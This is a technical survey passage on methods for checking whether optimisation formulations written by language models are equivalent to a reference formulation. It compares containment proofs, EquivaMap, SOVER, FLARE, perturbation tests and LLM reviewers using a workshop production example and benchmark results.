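Two formulations can have the same optimal value, the same optimal solutions or the same feasible set, either on one instance or on all of them. The table compares the workshop's reference formulation with the candidate that omits the sales limit of 70 bookshelves.

| Data | Same optimal value? | Same optimal solutions? | Same feasible set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | No |
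| Both products earn $50 | Yes | No | No |
| Bookshelf profit of $60 | No | No | No |
| Original profits, only 60 machine hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The profits don't affect the last column, because the feasible set doesn't depend on the objective. Omitting a constraint leaves the feasible set unchanged only when that constraint is redundant on that instance, as it is with 60 machine hours. Comparing feasible sets can catch omissions that never change the optimal value at the original profits.

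A correct candidate must also have the right objective. Zhu and Xu give the example of two formulations that both allow x to take any value from 0 to 1, but one minimises x and the other maximises it. Even formulations with the same optimal value can produce different plans. If x must be 0 or 1, minimising x and minimising 1 − x both give an optimal value of 0, but the first sets x to 0 and the second sets it to 1.

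### Checking containment

The earlier redundancy test can also show whether a candidate enforces an "at most" constraint from the reference. The evaluator maximises the constraint's left-hand side over the candidate's feasible set. For the sales limit, the maximum is again 100, above the limit of 70, and the solver reaches it with no desks and 100 bookshelves. This plan is a witness because it satisfies every constraint in the candidate but violates the sales limit. Anyone can check this by arithmetic, without trusting the solver.

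If every reference constraint passes this test, the reference allows every plan that the candidate allows, so the candidate is not missing any restriction. Testing the candidate's constraints over the reference's feasible set finds constraints that the language model invented. If all constraints pass in both directions, the feasible sets are equal.

If the workshop can instead sell up to 120 bookshelves, the maximum of y is still 100, so the candidate enforces this limit without including it as a constraint. To prove this, we can rewrite x ≥ 0 as −x ≤ 0 and add it to x + y ≤ 100, which gives y ≤ 100 and therefore y ≤ 120.

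If a linear constraint follows from other linear constraints that allow at least one plan, Farkas' lemma guarantees a proof of this kind. The evaluator multiplies each of the other constraints by a non-negative number (or any number, for an equation) and adds the results. The sum must have the same left-hand side as the constraint being proved and a right-hand side no larger than its limit. In this example, both multipliers are 1. A solver finds the multipliers as the shadow prices of the maximisation problem.

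If the machine hours rise to 150, the same multipliers give only y ≤ 150, which doesn't prove that y ≤ 120. A plan of 150 bookshelves is now a witness that the two formulations aren't equivalent, even though they had the same feasible set on one instance. Keeping the data as letters shows exactly when they agree. The constraints x + y ≤ H and x ≥ 0 imply y ≤ H, so the candidate enforces a sales limit of L whenever H ≤ L. If the problem text guarantees that the hours never exceed the sales limit, this proof covers every admissible instance. Otherwise, the candidate can allow plans that exceed the sales limit.

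Whole-number variables make containment harder to test. In the earlier example of choosing at most one project, one formulation has the three constraints a + b ≤ 1, b + c ≤ 1 and a + c ≤ 1, and the other has a + b + c ≤ 1. If the solver allows fractions, it can set each variable to a half and reach a total of 1.5, which would be a false witness. Requiring whole numbers lowers the maximum to 1, but the proof then needs an extra step. Adding the three constraints and halving the result gives a + b + c ≤ 1.5, and since the total is a whole number, it can't exceed 1. Larger problems may need many such steps, and a single containment check can be as hard as the original problem.

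### Finding the mapping with a language model

All of this assumes that the evaluator knows the mapping. Zhai and colleagues ask a language model to find it. Their method, EquivaMap, tests for "quasi-Karp equivalence", named after Richard Karp's reductions between hard problems. A candidate is quasi-Karp equivalent to a reference if an algorithm can produce a mapping that turns every optimal solution of the candidate into an optimal solution of the reference. Both the algorithm and the mapping must run in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

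The definition works in only one direction, so the reference may have optimal solutions that the candidate excludes. Zhai and colleagues defined it this way so that a candidate could contain symmetry-breaking constraints.

For each variable in the reference and the candidate, the language model receives a description, the constraints that contain the variable and whether it appears in the objective. It returns a linear formula for each reference variable in terms of the candidate's variables, such as x = t − y. The evaluator then solves both instances, converts the candidate's solution with these formulas, and checks that the result satisfies the reference constraints and attains the reference's optimal value. Zhai and colleagues repeat this up to three times and accept the candidate if any attempt succeeds.

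This procedure accepts the workshop candidate that omits the sales limit. The language model's mapping is correct, since x and y mean the same in both formulations. At the original profits, the candidate's only optimal solution is 100 desks, with a value of $5,000. That solution is also optimal for the reference, so the two instances meet the definition. EquivaMap is in effect the earlier check of the candidate's plan against the reference, with a mapping added, and it misses the same omissions.

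The definition covers every optimal solution, but the program tests only the one that the solver returns. If both products earn $50, making 100 bookshelves is an optimal solution, but EquivaMap still accepts the candidate if the solver returns 100 desks instead.

A strange enough mapping could even hide an omission that changes the plan. At a bookshelf profit of $60, the candidate's solution is 100 bookshelves. If the mapping set the reference's desks to 0.3 times the candidate's bookshelves, and the reference's bookshelves to 0.7 times that number, the converted plan would be 30 desks and 70 bookshelves, the correct optimum. The final check wouldn't reject this mapping, although a language model is unlikely to propose it, because it is given the formulations with letters in place of the data and matches variables by meaning.

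For linear programs, the definition rules out very little. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so the algorithm that produces the mapping could solve the reference itself and return a "mapping" that always outputs that answer. Zhai and colleagues therefore say the definition is meaningful only for NP-hard problems, which have no known polynomial-time algorithm. Yet 651 of the 1,842 pairs they tested are linear programs, so the results on those pairs depend on the language model proposing sensible mappings.

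These pairs come from EquivaFormulation, their dataset of rewritten NLP4LP problems. They shuffled the variables and constraints and had GPT-4o reword the descriptions so that the language model couldn't rely on position or wording. With GPT-4 finding the mappings, EquivaMap classified every pair correctly. Simply asking a language model whether two formulations were equivalent worked much worse. When the second formulation added a constraint that followed from the others, the language model recognised only 3.3% of the pairs as equivalent.

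The dataset also includes 173 pairs, labelled as not equivalent, in which Zhai and colleagues deleted constraints they describe as tight (binding) at the optimum. EquivaMap rejected all 173. Optimal-value matching did too, which means each deletion must have changed the optimal value. These pairs therefore don't test how either method handles omissions that leave the value unchanged.

Bhattacharyya and Baranwal instead describe the same class of pairs as deletions of constraints that are inactive at the optimum. One example from Zhai and colleagues fits this second description better. In it, a laundromat wants to buy as few washing machines as possible. The altered formulation keeps the minimum number of items to wash but drops the energy limit, the cap on the share of top-loading machines and the minimum number of front-loading machines. The washing requirement is probably what forces the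 laundromat to buy machines, in which case the three deleted constraints could all be slack.

When Bhattacharyya and Baranwal ran EquivaMap's released code on their 243 pairs of this kind, it rejected 197. If every deletion had left the optimal solution unchanged, EquivaMap should have accepted nearly all of them with correct mappings. Only some of the deletions may have left it unchanged, or wrong mappings may have caused many of the rejections. Solving both formulations in each pair would show how many deletions changed the optimal value.

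Wrong mappings caused some errors elsewhere. In the same reproduction, EquivaMap recognised as equivalent only 166 of 243 formulations that differed only in the scale of the objective, and its overall accuracy was 89%. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal attribute its errors to inaccurate, incomplete or ambiguous mappings. They were testing a competitor to their own method and used different language models, so EquivaMap may be able to do better.

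### Searching for a counterexample

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a logical statement about unknown numbers and either finds numbers that make it true, proves that none exist, or stops without an answer. To prove that two formulations agree, the evaluator gives the solver a statement describing a disagreement between them. If the solver proves that no numbers make this statement true, the formulations agree.

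Autoformulation, a system by Astorga and colleagues (2024), builds a formulation in stages and explores many alternatives. While doing so, it saves time by using an SMT solver to discard alternatives that differ from another only in how they are written. A language model writes all the alternatives, so two being equivalent doesn't show that either is correct.

Bhattacharyya and Baranwal use the SMT solver Z3 to compare a candidate formulation with a reference. Their method, SOVER, has a language model propose mappings for both the variables and the data. Z3 then searches for two kinds of disagreement.

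The first is a plan that satisfies only one formulation's constraints. For the workshop, any plan with more than 70 bookshelves that fits within the machine hours is an example. The search covers the whole feasible set, so it can find such a plan even though the best plan contains no bookshelves.

The second is a pair of feasible plans that the two objectives rank differently. For example, the earlier candidate uses a bookshelf profit of $57 when the true figure is $60. Under the true objective, 51 bookshelves ($3,060) rank above 60 desks ($3,000), but under the candidate's objective they earn only $2,907 and rank below the desks. A candidate that measures profit in cents passes because the change of unit leaves every ranking the same.

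If neither disagreement exists, the two formulations allow the same plans and rank them in the same order, so they have the same optimal solutions.

SOVER classified 241 of the 243 constraint deletions correctly, compared with 197 for the reproduction of EquivaMap. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal excluded the EquivaFormulation pairs in which the second formulation has an added constraint that follows from the others. SOVER was right on 2,173 of the 2,178 pairs they kept. Z3 took 0.03 seconds per pair on average, and the language model took almost all of the remaining seven seconds. These are small textbook problems, and Bhattacharyya and Baranwal warn that Z3's running time can grow exponentially on industrial formulations with thousands of whole-number variables and constraints. They stop each run after 10 seconds, and a run that times out proves nothing about the candidate.

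SOVER also fixes the size of every list before it compares formulations. The problem text may allow any number of products, but the comparison might use three. A candidate that limits the sales of only the first three products would then pass. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal note that a proof for every size would need an extra argument, such as induction.

A wrong mapping of variables will usually make SOVER reject a correct candidate, because the solver finds a disagreement caused by the mapping. A wrong mapping of the data could be worse, because it could make SOVER accept an incorrect candidate. Suppose a candidate for the metal problem has swapped the two limits, so that water use must be at most Q and pollution at most W. If the language model pairs the reference's W with the candidate's Q, and Q with W, the formulations look equivalent. SOVER's prompt makes this mistake more likely by encouraging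 the language model to choose the pairing that makes the equations match. A benchmark can prevent it by fixing the names of the data in advance, so that the water limit has the same name in both formulations.

### Exact certificates and undecided cases

ModelEquivBench, the evaluation by Zhu and Xu, uses a program rather than a language model to find mappings. The program tries a fixed list of them: matching variables by name, reordering them, replacing yes-or-no variables with their opposites, and dropping extra variables. It then checks separately whether the feasible sets, the rankings of plans, the optimal values and the optimal solutions agree.

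The program needs Farkas multipliers for every constraint in both directions to prove that two feasible sets are equal, or a complete list of assignments if all the variables are yes-or-no. A second program then checks the proof using exact fractions, so rounding errors can't affect the check. Across the three language models that Zhu and Xu tested, all 731 proofs and witnesses passed this check.

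With the obvious mapping, the workshop candidate is a strict relaxation, meaning that it allows everything the reference allows and more. To prove that the formulations differ, the program must also rule out every other mapping. The only other mapping here swaps desks and bookshelves. A plan of 100 bookshelves is a witness against that one too, so the program can prove that the feasible sets differ.

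For most real candidates, the program couldn't decide whether the feasible sets were equal. The table shows how many candidates reached each stage, out of 346 prompts per language model.

| Result | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code produced a readable formulation | 334 | 156 | 196 |
| Program found a mapping | 277 | 130 | 164 |
| Feasible sets proved equal or different | 114 | 45 | 87 |
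| Rankings of plans proved equal or different | 139 | 40 | 91 |
| Optimal values proved equal or different | 149 | 67 | 101 |
| Optimal solutions proved to correspond | 70 | 16 | 58 |

Even among candidates with a mapping, the program determined whether the feasible sets were equal in only 246 of 571 cases (43%). The other candidates may be right or wrong. Time was one reason for the undecided cases, as 144 candidates reached the 120-second limit on at least one comparison. The program also never determined whether the feasible sets were equal for a candidate with extra variables, although it is designed to handle some of these candidates. It can confirm that the optimal solutions correspond, but it cannot prove that they differ.

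Counting undecided cases as failures would penalise candidates for the limits of the program. Dropping them would also distort the score, since small and simple formulations are easier to decide. Zhu and Xu therefore report the undecided cases separately. An evaluator who needs a verdict on every candidate could use these proofs where they exist and test the other candidates on several instances.

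### Proofs that cover every instance

EquivaMap and ModelEquivBench check formulations with particular numbers filled in, and SOVER checks formulations of a fixed size. *FLARE* (Robbins, Lawless and colleagues, 2026) looks for proofs that hold for all data and all sizes. It uses Lean, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof).

Their definition of a reformulation has four parts. The first is a rule that converts the reference's data into data for the candidate. The second converts every feasible plan of the reference into a feasible plan of the candidate, and the third does the reverse and must run in polynomial time. The fourth is a strictly increasing function that converts the reference's objective values into the candidate's, such as multiplying by 100 to turn dollars into cents. Whenever the second or third rule converts a plan, this function must map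 the reference plan's objective value to the candidate plan's. Under these conditions, the third rule converts any optimal solution of the candidate into an optimal solution of the reference.

When only the original instance is considered, the workshop candidate without the sales limit meets these conditions. The candidate allows every plan that the reference allows, so those plans can stay unchanged. A candidate plan with too many bookshelves can be converted into a desks-only plan with the same profit. For example, 100 bookshelves become 60 desks, and both plans earn $3,000.

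The omission fails once the definition has to cover other data. With 114 machine hours and the original profits, both formulations have an optimal value of $5,700, so the function for objective values must leave 5,700 unchanged. With 100 hours and a bookshelf profit of $60, the reference's optimal value is $5,700 and the candidate's is $6,000, so the same function must turn 5,700 into 6,000. No function can do both, so no valid proof exists. (Robbins and colleagues intend the definition for NP-hard problems, which the workshop is not, but the argument doesn't depend on this.)

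Some correct candidates also get different verdicts under the three methods' definitions. This table shows the verdict under each definition, assuming that the method finds the right mapping and finishes in time.

| Candidate | EquivaMap | SOVER | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the sales limit, original data | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Measures profit in cents | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Adds a symmetry-breaking constraint for two identical machines | Accept | Reject | Accept |
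| Requires "at least 100" units when the text says "exactly 100" | Accept | Reject | Reject |

FLARE can handle the identical machines because its rule for plans swaps their workloads whenever the first does less than the second. The last candidate gives the right purchases as long as prices are positive, but it also allows expensive purchases of more than 100 units, which the reference excludes. The SOVER and FLARE definitions both cover all feasible plans, including those nobody would choose. Robbins and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may reject a reformulation that keeps every optimal plan and removes only worse ones.

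To apply the definition, a language-model agent translates both formulations and the given conversion of the data into Lean, then tries to prove that the formulations are equivalent. FLARE accepts the candidate only if Lean confirms the proof, with no skipped steps or added assumptions. If the agent fails, the candidate may still be correct, because the agent may have missed a valid proof.

The proof also applies only to the Lean versions of the formulations. If the agent accidentally left the sales limit out of the Lean version of the reference, it could prove the faulty candidate correct. Robbins and colleagues found no errors of this kind when they had a language model audit the translations from their main experiment and had people review some of them. They suggest that an ordinary program could translate formulations written in a standard modelling language, which would remove the risk.

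### Results on FormulationBench

Robbins and colleagues built FormulationBench, a dataset of 20 problems and 109 formulations, to test for errors that appear only on some instances. Using Claude Opus 5 as the language model, they evaluated the methods on 54 pairs of formulations from the dataset's NP-hard problems, of which 42 are valid reformulations and 12 are not. In FLARE-NL, a version that costs less to run, the language model receives the definition and returns a verdict without a proof.

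| Method | Invalid pairs accepted (of 12) | Valid pairs rejected (of 42) | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal-value matching | 7 | 2 | 2 seconds | Not given |
| EquivaMap | 5 | 5 | 6 seconds | $0.03 |
| FLARE | 0 | 0 | 411 seconds | $1.18 |
| FLARE-NL | 0 | 0 | 14 seconds | $0.05 |

Two of the invalid pairs replace a whole number with its decimal digits, a change that EquivaFormulation labels as equivalent. The change is harmless on one instance if there are enough digits. But if a workshop formulation has only two digits for the number of desks, it can't represent 100 desks. It gives the right answer with 99 machine hours, but with 100 it returns 99 desks and one bookshelf, worth $4,980.

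Another three pairs contain invalid cutting planes. Cutting planes are extra constraints meant to speed up the solver without excluding any whole-number plan. These came from EvoCut, a system in which language models propose such constraints and test them by running a solver. One of them, for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities), forbids any loop of three cities that includes the first city. This is valid when there are more than three cities, because such a loop would leave some out, but with exactly three it forbids the only possible trip.

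Optimal-value matching and EquivaMap both accepted these five pairs. The errors are extra restrictions rather than omitted constraints, but both kinds of error go unnoticed when they don't affect the result on the test instance. Optimal-value matching also accepted two pairs of different formulations with the same objective, but EquivaMap rejected both pairs.

FormulationBench probably doesn't test omitted slack constraints, because both optimal-value matching and EquivaMap would normally accept such an omission, and the only invalid pairs they both accepted involved digits or cutting planes. The evidence that FLARE rejects these omissions therefore comes from its definition and Lean's checking, not from this experiment. FLARE-NL has no proof to support its verdicts. It accepted none of the 12 invalid pairs, but with so few pairs, its true false-acceptance rate on similar ones could be as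 high as 22% at 95% confidence.

Finding proofs still takes a strong language model. FLARE's accuracy fell to 79.6% when DeepSeek V4 Pro replaced Opus 5, and Robbins and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's false rejections to failed proofs. Some problems rely on standard results that Lean's libraries don't yet contain, so the agent has to prove those too. The most expensive verdict with Opus 5 cost $8.02.

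The evaluator must also state which data are admissible. Robbins and colleagues tested FLARE-NL without the assumptions that the problem texts leave unstated, and allowed the language model to add any it found reasonable. Accuracy fell from 100% to 93% for Opus 5, and from 96% to 76% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the workshop example, if a language model assumes that the machine hours never exceed the number of bookshelves the workshop can sell, it can correctly prove that leaving out the sales limit does no harm.

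### When the reference is wrong

These methods prove only that a candidate agrees with the reference, so an omission in the reference leads to wrong verdicts, just as it does in optimal-value matching. Using FLARE, Robbins and colleagues found a related problem in earlier work, where four reformulations that Ferchtandiker and colleagues (2025) had proposed with the help of language models were wrong or needed unstated assumptions.

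A witness makes such errors easier to find than a mismatch between two optimal values does. If the reference omits the sales limit and the candidate includes it, the containment check produces a plan of 100 bookshelves that the reference allows and the candidate forbids. Someone who has never seen either formulation can check this plan against the problem text, which says the workshop can sell at most 70, and conclude that the reference is wrong.

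## Testing a formulation when no reference exists

A firm that uses a language model to formulate its own planning problem has the problem text and a candidate formulation, but no reference formulation or correct optimal value. It can still change the numbers in the problem and check whether the candidate responds as the text implies. It can also have a reviewer, usually another language model, compare the candidate with the text.

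### Pushing a number to an extreme

Suppose the mine in the metal problem were allowed almost no pollution. Both processes pollute, so the mine would have to stop work, and a formulation that still returned 2,250 units of metal could not be enforcing the limit. Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a test on this idea in *ReLoop*.

ReLoop first uses a language model to list up to ten constraints that the problem text requires, with the data each one uses. It then multiplies a capacity by 0.001, a demand by 100 or any other number by 0.01, and solves the candidate again. If the instance becomes infeasible or the optimal value changes by at least 30%, the constraint counts as present. If the value changes by less than 5%, ReLoop reports that the constraint is probably missing and has the language model repair the code. It treats changes between these thresholds as uncertain and leaves the code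 alone. A similar test looks for missing terms in the objective by making costs tiny or revenues huge.

In the metal problem, the test cuts the pollution limit from 1,350 units to 1.35, which is too low to allow a single run of either process. The correct formulation now returns 0, so it passes. The candidate without a pollution limit still returns 2,250, so it fails. The test therefore finds, without a reference, an omission that optimal-value matching misses.

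The same test gives a false positive in the workshop example. Cutting the limit on bookshelf sales from 70 to 0.07 leaves the best plan at 100 desks and the value at $5,000, so ReLoop would wrongly report that the correct formulation omits the limit. The faulty candidate's value doesn't change either, so the test can't distinguish the two. Even with a bookshelf profit of $60, the correct formulation's value falls only from $5,700 to about $5,001, or 12%, which ReLoop classes as uncertain.

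False alarms can do damage because they prompt the language model to edit correct code. To limit this, ReLoop undoes any repair that changes the optimal value by more than 4%, but some correct repairs change it by more. At a bookshelf profit of $60, restoring the missing sales limit lowers the candidate's optimal value from $6,000 to $5,700, or 5%, so ReLoop would return to the faulty version.

### RetailOpt-190 and the 90-point gap

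Lian and colleagues also built RetailOpt-190, a benchmark on managing perishable stock. It has 38 scenarios in eight families, each in five versions: one with the original numbers and four with demand and storage capacity varied by up to 15%. The basic scenario has three products, five distribution centres and 20 periods. Others add features such as minimum orders, transfers between centres or customer returns. The language model receives each version as a separate problem, so each formulation is tested on only one set of numbers.

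The best-known result from this benchmark is Lian and colleagues' "feasibility-correctness gap" of up to 90 percentage points. The gap is the share of programs for which the solver finds a feasible plan minus the share whose optimal value matches the reference. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote its programs directly, 91.1% produced a feasible plan and 0.5% (one program in 190) had a matching value.

"Correctness" here therefore means matching the optimal value. Every formulation in the gap has the wrong value, so an ordinary benchmark would reject it. RetailOpt-190 could still accept some wrong formulations, because in many of its scenarios the labour limits are too high to bind, and a candidate could omit them and still match the optimal value.

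Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, repeat the 0.5% figure and call it "formulation correctness". They also credit ReLoop's perturbation tests with raising Claude Opus 4.6's score from 22.6% to 31.1%. The table shows the results as Lian and colleagues added each part of their system.

| Method | Claude: feasible plan | Claude: matching value | DeepSeek: feasible plan | DeepSeek: matching value |
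|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 72.1% | 22.6% | 91.1% | 0.5% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 93.7% | 31.1% | 53.2% | 3.7% |
| Plus repair of crashes and infeasible programs | 99.5% | 31.1% | 97.4% | 5.8% |
| Plus perturbation tests | 100.0% | 31.1% | 97.4% | 5.8% |

All of Claude's improvement came from the step-by-step prompt. The perturbation tests didn't raise either language model's share of matching values. Lian and colleagues explain that most of the remaining errors are coherent formulations of a different problem, whose results change plausibly when the input numbers change. Three smaller language models matched none of the 190 values, with or without ReLoop.

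Some of the low scores may be due to false rejections. Lian and colleagues print a sample prompt that requires the language model to implement certain equations exactly as written. One of these equations divides each product's output among the distribution centres in fixed shares, whereas their reference formulation chooses the amount for each centre separately. If every centre has plenty of storage, the two should reach the same optimal cost. If one centre has nearly all the storage, as in one scenario from the resources family, the reference formulation can send more stock there and reach a lower cost. All five language models scored 0% on that family. If the prompts for that family contain the same equation, a candidate formulation that implemented it as written could have failed for that reason.

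The perturbation tests improved accuracy more on the harder part of MAMO, where the problems are shorter. They raised Claude's accuracy from 75.4% to 79.8%, correcting 11 answers and making 2 correct ones wrong, and DeepSeek's from 60.6% to 62.6%. Lian and colleagues attribute the larger improvement to simpler errors, such as a single missing constraint. These scores also come from comparing optimal values, so restoring a constraint that was slack on the benchmark's data does not raise them.

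### Why no threshold is both sound and useful

Li and Hai reimplemented the threshold rule and ran it on the 326 annotated NL4OPT formulations from which they made their mutants. It flagged 86.8% of the mutants with a missing constraint, but also 54.9% of the correct formulations, so a flag is only weak evidence of an omission. If 20 of 100 candidates had an omission and 80 were correct, the rule would flag about 17 of the faulty ones and 44 of the correct ones.

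The false alarms occur when the best plan leaves some resource unused, which is common. In Li and Hai's three-depot bakery example, the best plan keeps the Aston depot closed. Cutting Aston's capacity does not change the optimal value, so the rule flags a correct formulation.

Changing the threshold doesn't solve this. The optimal value of the correct workshop formulation moves by exactly 0%, so any threshold above zero flags it, and a threshold of zero never flags anything. Li and Hai call a test sound if every correct formulation passes it. They prove that any positive threshold makes the rule always flag some correct formulations, so no threshold makes it both sound and able to find errors.

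An unsound test can still be worth using. Li and Hai estimate that the threshold rule becomes cheaper overall than their sound tests once using a wrong formulation costs at least 1.75 times as much as reviewing a flagged candidate. A bad production plan will usually cost far more than that. The estimate treats candidates with the right optimal value as correct and ignores how a precise error report helps the reviewer. Still, it suggests that a firm with people to check the flags might accept many false alarms. Soundness matters more when a program acts on the flags automatically. On the easier part of MAMO, Li and Hai got 43.6% of the problems right by taking the most common answer among several candidates. The score fell to 29.8% when they first removed the candidates that the threshold rule flagged.

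### Tests that every correct formulation passes

Li and Hai's alternative uses the theory of how optimal values respond to changes in the data. Each number in the problem text has a role, such as a capacity, a requirement, a cost, a profit or the amount of a resource that one unit uses. That role limits how the optimal value can respond when the number changes, whatever the other numbers are.

The simplest tests change one input and check which way the optimal value moves. Raising a capacity keeps every plan that was allowed before, so the optimal value can't get worse. Raising a requirement or a cost can't improve it. Suppose a candidate formulation of the workshop problem reverses the sales limit, requiring at least 70 bookshelves instead of at most 70. It returns $3,600, but when the limit rises to 80, it returns $3,400. Being able to sell more bookshelves can't reduce the workshop's profit,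 so the candidate must be wrong, even if nobody knows that the correct value is $5,000.

A direction test can't reveal a missing constraint, because it passes even if the optimal value stays the same. Only a test that requires the value to change, or to equal a specific number, can do so.

The certified extreme-value test from the section on several instances sets a capacity to zero or a requirement to a very large number, and checks that the candidate formulation becomes infeasible. Li and Hai run it only after a solver has confirmed that the reference formulation becomes infeasible under the same change. This prevents false alarms, but it means the test needs a reference.

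The price-out test makes one activity so expensive, or so demanding of some resource, that no good plan uses it. The optimal value must then equal the value with that activity fixed at zero, provided that some plan can do without it. In the version of the workshop with 200 planks of wood, a candidate that omits the limit on planks still returns the correct $5,000. The evaluator then raises the number of planks needed per desk from 2 to a million. The correct formulation now returns $2,000, from bookshelves alone, whether or not desks are allowed. The candidate has no plank limit, so its best plan is still 100 desks for $5,000. It returns $2,100 when desks are forbidden, and it fails the test because the two values differ.

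Setting a product's profit to zero wouldn't work as a substitute. If customers bought bookshelves only together with desks, a correct plan would still include desks even if the desks earned nothing.

Exchange tests swap all the numbers belonging to two activities with the same kinds of constraints. In the metal problem, swapping the numbers of processes J and P only exchanges their names, so the optimal value must stay at 2,250. Suppose a candidate counts ten times the true pollution from process J. It returns 2,250 on the original data because the best plan doesn't use J, and its value moves in the right direction when any single number changes. After the swap, it returns 1,019 instead of 2,250. Li and Hai prove that such scale errors pass every test in their set that changes one number at a time. The full set caught 38.8% of their mutants with one number multiplied by ten, almost all through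 exchange tests.

The whole set takes about 25 solver runs and 0.014 seconds per formulation on these small problems. The table shows how often it flagged formulations, with and without the annotated reference.

| Formulation | Threshold rule | Li and Hai's tests, with reference | Li and Hai's tests, without reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Constraint left out | 86.8% | 42.9% | 0.0% |
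| Inequality reversed | 63.6% | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| Two limits swapped | 62.9% | 41.4% | 16.5% |
| Term missing from the objective | 89.8% | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| Wrong direction of optimisation | 56.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The proofs predict the 0.0% for correct formulations. Li and Hai took the roles of the numbers from the same annotations as the formulations, so the result mainly confirms that their program does what the proofs require. The guarantee has one exception. Because the program uses a million and a billion as its prohibitive prices, Li and Hai show that it can flag a correct formulation whose own costs differ by factors that large.

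A language model has to assign the roles, and it makes mistakes. Most of the 155 Qwen candidates that had the right optimal value but failed these tests were faithful to the text, and failed because the model had mislabelled numbers. The more lenient version skips a test when the candidate uses a number in a different kind of place than its label implies. Across all the NL4OPT candidates, this raised the share of flagged candidates that had wrong optimal values from 62.7% to 92.0%, but lowered the share of wrong-valued candidates that the tests caught from 27.6% to 15.9%.

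### Why the tests miss every omission without a reference

With the reference available, the tests caught 42.9% of the 846 omissions, including all 270 for which the solver could confirm that the correct formulation would become infeasible at an extreme value. They also caught 40.4% of the 1,321 mutants in the earlier count that kept the correct optimal value. But an evaluator with a reference could also solve both formulations on new data, so these figures are weak evidence of how much the tests would help a firm that has only the text.

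For the setting without a reference, Li and Hai took the expected responses from the candidate's own structure. The workshop candidate that omits the sales limit is a correct formulation for a workshop that can sell any number of bookshelves. When the profits or machine hours change, it responds exactly as that workshop's formulation should. The number 70 appears nowhere in the candidate, so that number has no role and no test changes it. The extreme-value test is also unavailable, because confirming the result on the candidate and then testing the candidate would be the same solver run.

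The same reasoning applies to every omission, so the detection rate is exactly zero and more tests of this kind wouldn't raise it. The tests still caught every candidate that optimised in the wrong direction, because the instruction to maximise or minimise came from outside the candidate. To detect a missing sales limit, the evaluator likewise needs a source outside the candidate that shows the limit exists.

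### Lists of constraints taken from the text

When no reference formulation exists, the evaluator can take the requirements from the problem text. A language model or a person can list them without writing a formulation, and the evaluator can then look for each one in the candidate.

A basic test checks whether the candidate uses every number on the list. The workshop candidate would fail because it never uses the 70. Li and Hai use a restricted format in which formulations refer to quantities by label, and one of its rules rejects candidates with unused quantities. They don't seem to have enforced this rule strictly, since some Qwen2.5-7B candidates for the bakery problem reached the solver without working delivery requirements and returned a cost of $0. The experiment with deleted constraints measured only the solver-based tests, so its result of zero doesn't count anything this rule might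 catch.

Checking that a candidate formulation uses every number in the text can't find a missing constraint that has no number of its own. For example, the text may say that a depot can ship only if it operates, or that stock left over on Monday is available on Tuesday. When Li and Hai deleted the operating rule for the Brook depot, their tests didn't flag the candidate. The check would also reject a correct candidate for ignoring an irrelevant number in the text.

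A list also allows a better solver test than pushing a limit to an extreme. The containment check from the previous section needs only one required constraint at a time, so "at most 70 bookshelves" is enough to expose the faulty workshop candidate. The result doesn't depend on the profits or on a chosen threshold, but someone still has to work out which of the candidate's variables represents bookshelves. VRPCoder, a related method for vehicle routing described by Li and Hai, tests a generated program with plans that break exactly one rule.

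All of these checks depend on the list being complete, but the language model that writes it may make the same mistake as the one that wrote the candidate. For example, both might treat the statement that the workshop "has customers for 70 bookshelves" as background rather than a constraint. Suppose each model misses 10% of constraints. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1% of constraints. If the list omits half of the constraints missing from the candidate, both miss 5%, and the check finds only half of the candidate's omissions.

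ReLoop uses the same language model for both jobs, and Lian and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the failures coincide. ReLoop's list is also limited to ten constraints, while the problems in RetailOpt-190 have more than 20 interacting constraints. The dependence is even stronger in Li and Hai's system, where the generator may refer only to quantities on the list. If the list lacks the 70, the generator can't write the sales limit, and the check for unused quantities still passes.

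Using a different language model to make the list should help, as should making several lists. Combining the lists is better than keeping only the items that most of them share, because an easily overlooked requirement may appear on just one. A library of standard constraints, such as the one *OptiLoop* (2026) uses when generating formulations, could prompt questions about capacity or stock balance that the text answers only indirectly. The firm's staff can also check a list written in ordinary words, even if they couldn't read the formulation.

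*SAC-Opt* extracts the required elements from the problem text, reconstructs the corresponding elements from the generated code, and corrects only those that don't match. It reports accuracy gains averaging 7.7% over seven datasets and reaching 21.9% on the harder part of MAMO. Overall accuracy doesn't show how many of the corrections restored a missing constraint.

### Language models as reviewers

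A language model can also review the candidate formulation directly. This can catch an omission that doesn't affect any solver result, such as a sales limit that appears in the text but not in the formulation. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) reviews both the formulation's structure and its solution, and accuracy dropped when either review was removed. In the original workshop problem, only the structural review could find the missing sales limit, because the solution of 100 desks is within that limit.

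OptArgus, Li and colleagues' system, divides the work among several language-model agents. A coordinating agent reads the problem text, the written formulation and the solver code, then decides which specialists to consult. The four specialists examine the objective, the variables, the constraints and the match between formulation and code. They use a catalogue of 83 error types. The constraint specialist considers both the constraints the text suggests and those the candidate contains, so it can report a missing one. The coordinator can ask a second specialist to review a finding before the system merges the reports.

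To test OptArgus, Li and colleagues assembled 484 correct formulations, 1,266 with deliberate errors and 6,292 written by language models, which experts in operations research labelled. They report that OptArgus raised fewer false alarms than a single agent given the same material, located deliberate errors more accurately and detected more of the language models' own errors.

According to the expert labels, up to 31.1% of a language model's formulations with the correct optimal value contained an error. This figure is the worst case, not an average, and it includes errors that may not matter on every problem, such as a missing whole-number requirement. But it is far above the 6.4% that Li and Hai could establish from their partial review of Qwen candidates.

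Li and Hai compared several reviewers on 132 mutants (12 for each of 11 kinds of change) and 60 correct formulations. Each language model received the problem text and the formulation and had to answer "correct" or "incorrect".

| Reviewer | Mutants flagged | Correct formulations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, majority of five answers | 93.2% | 11.7% |
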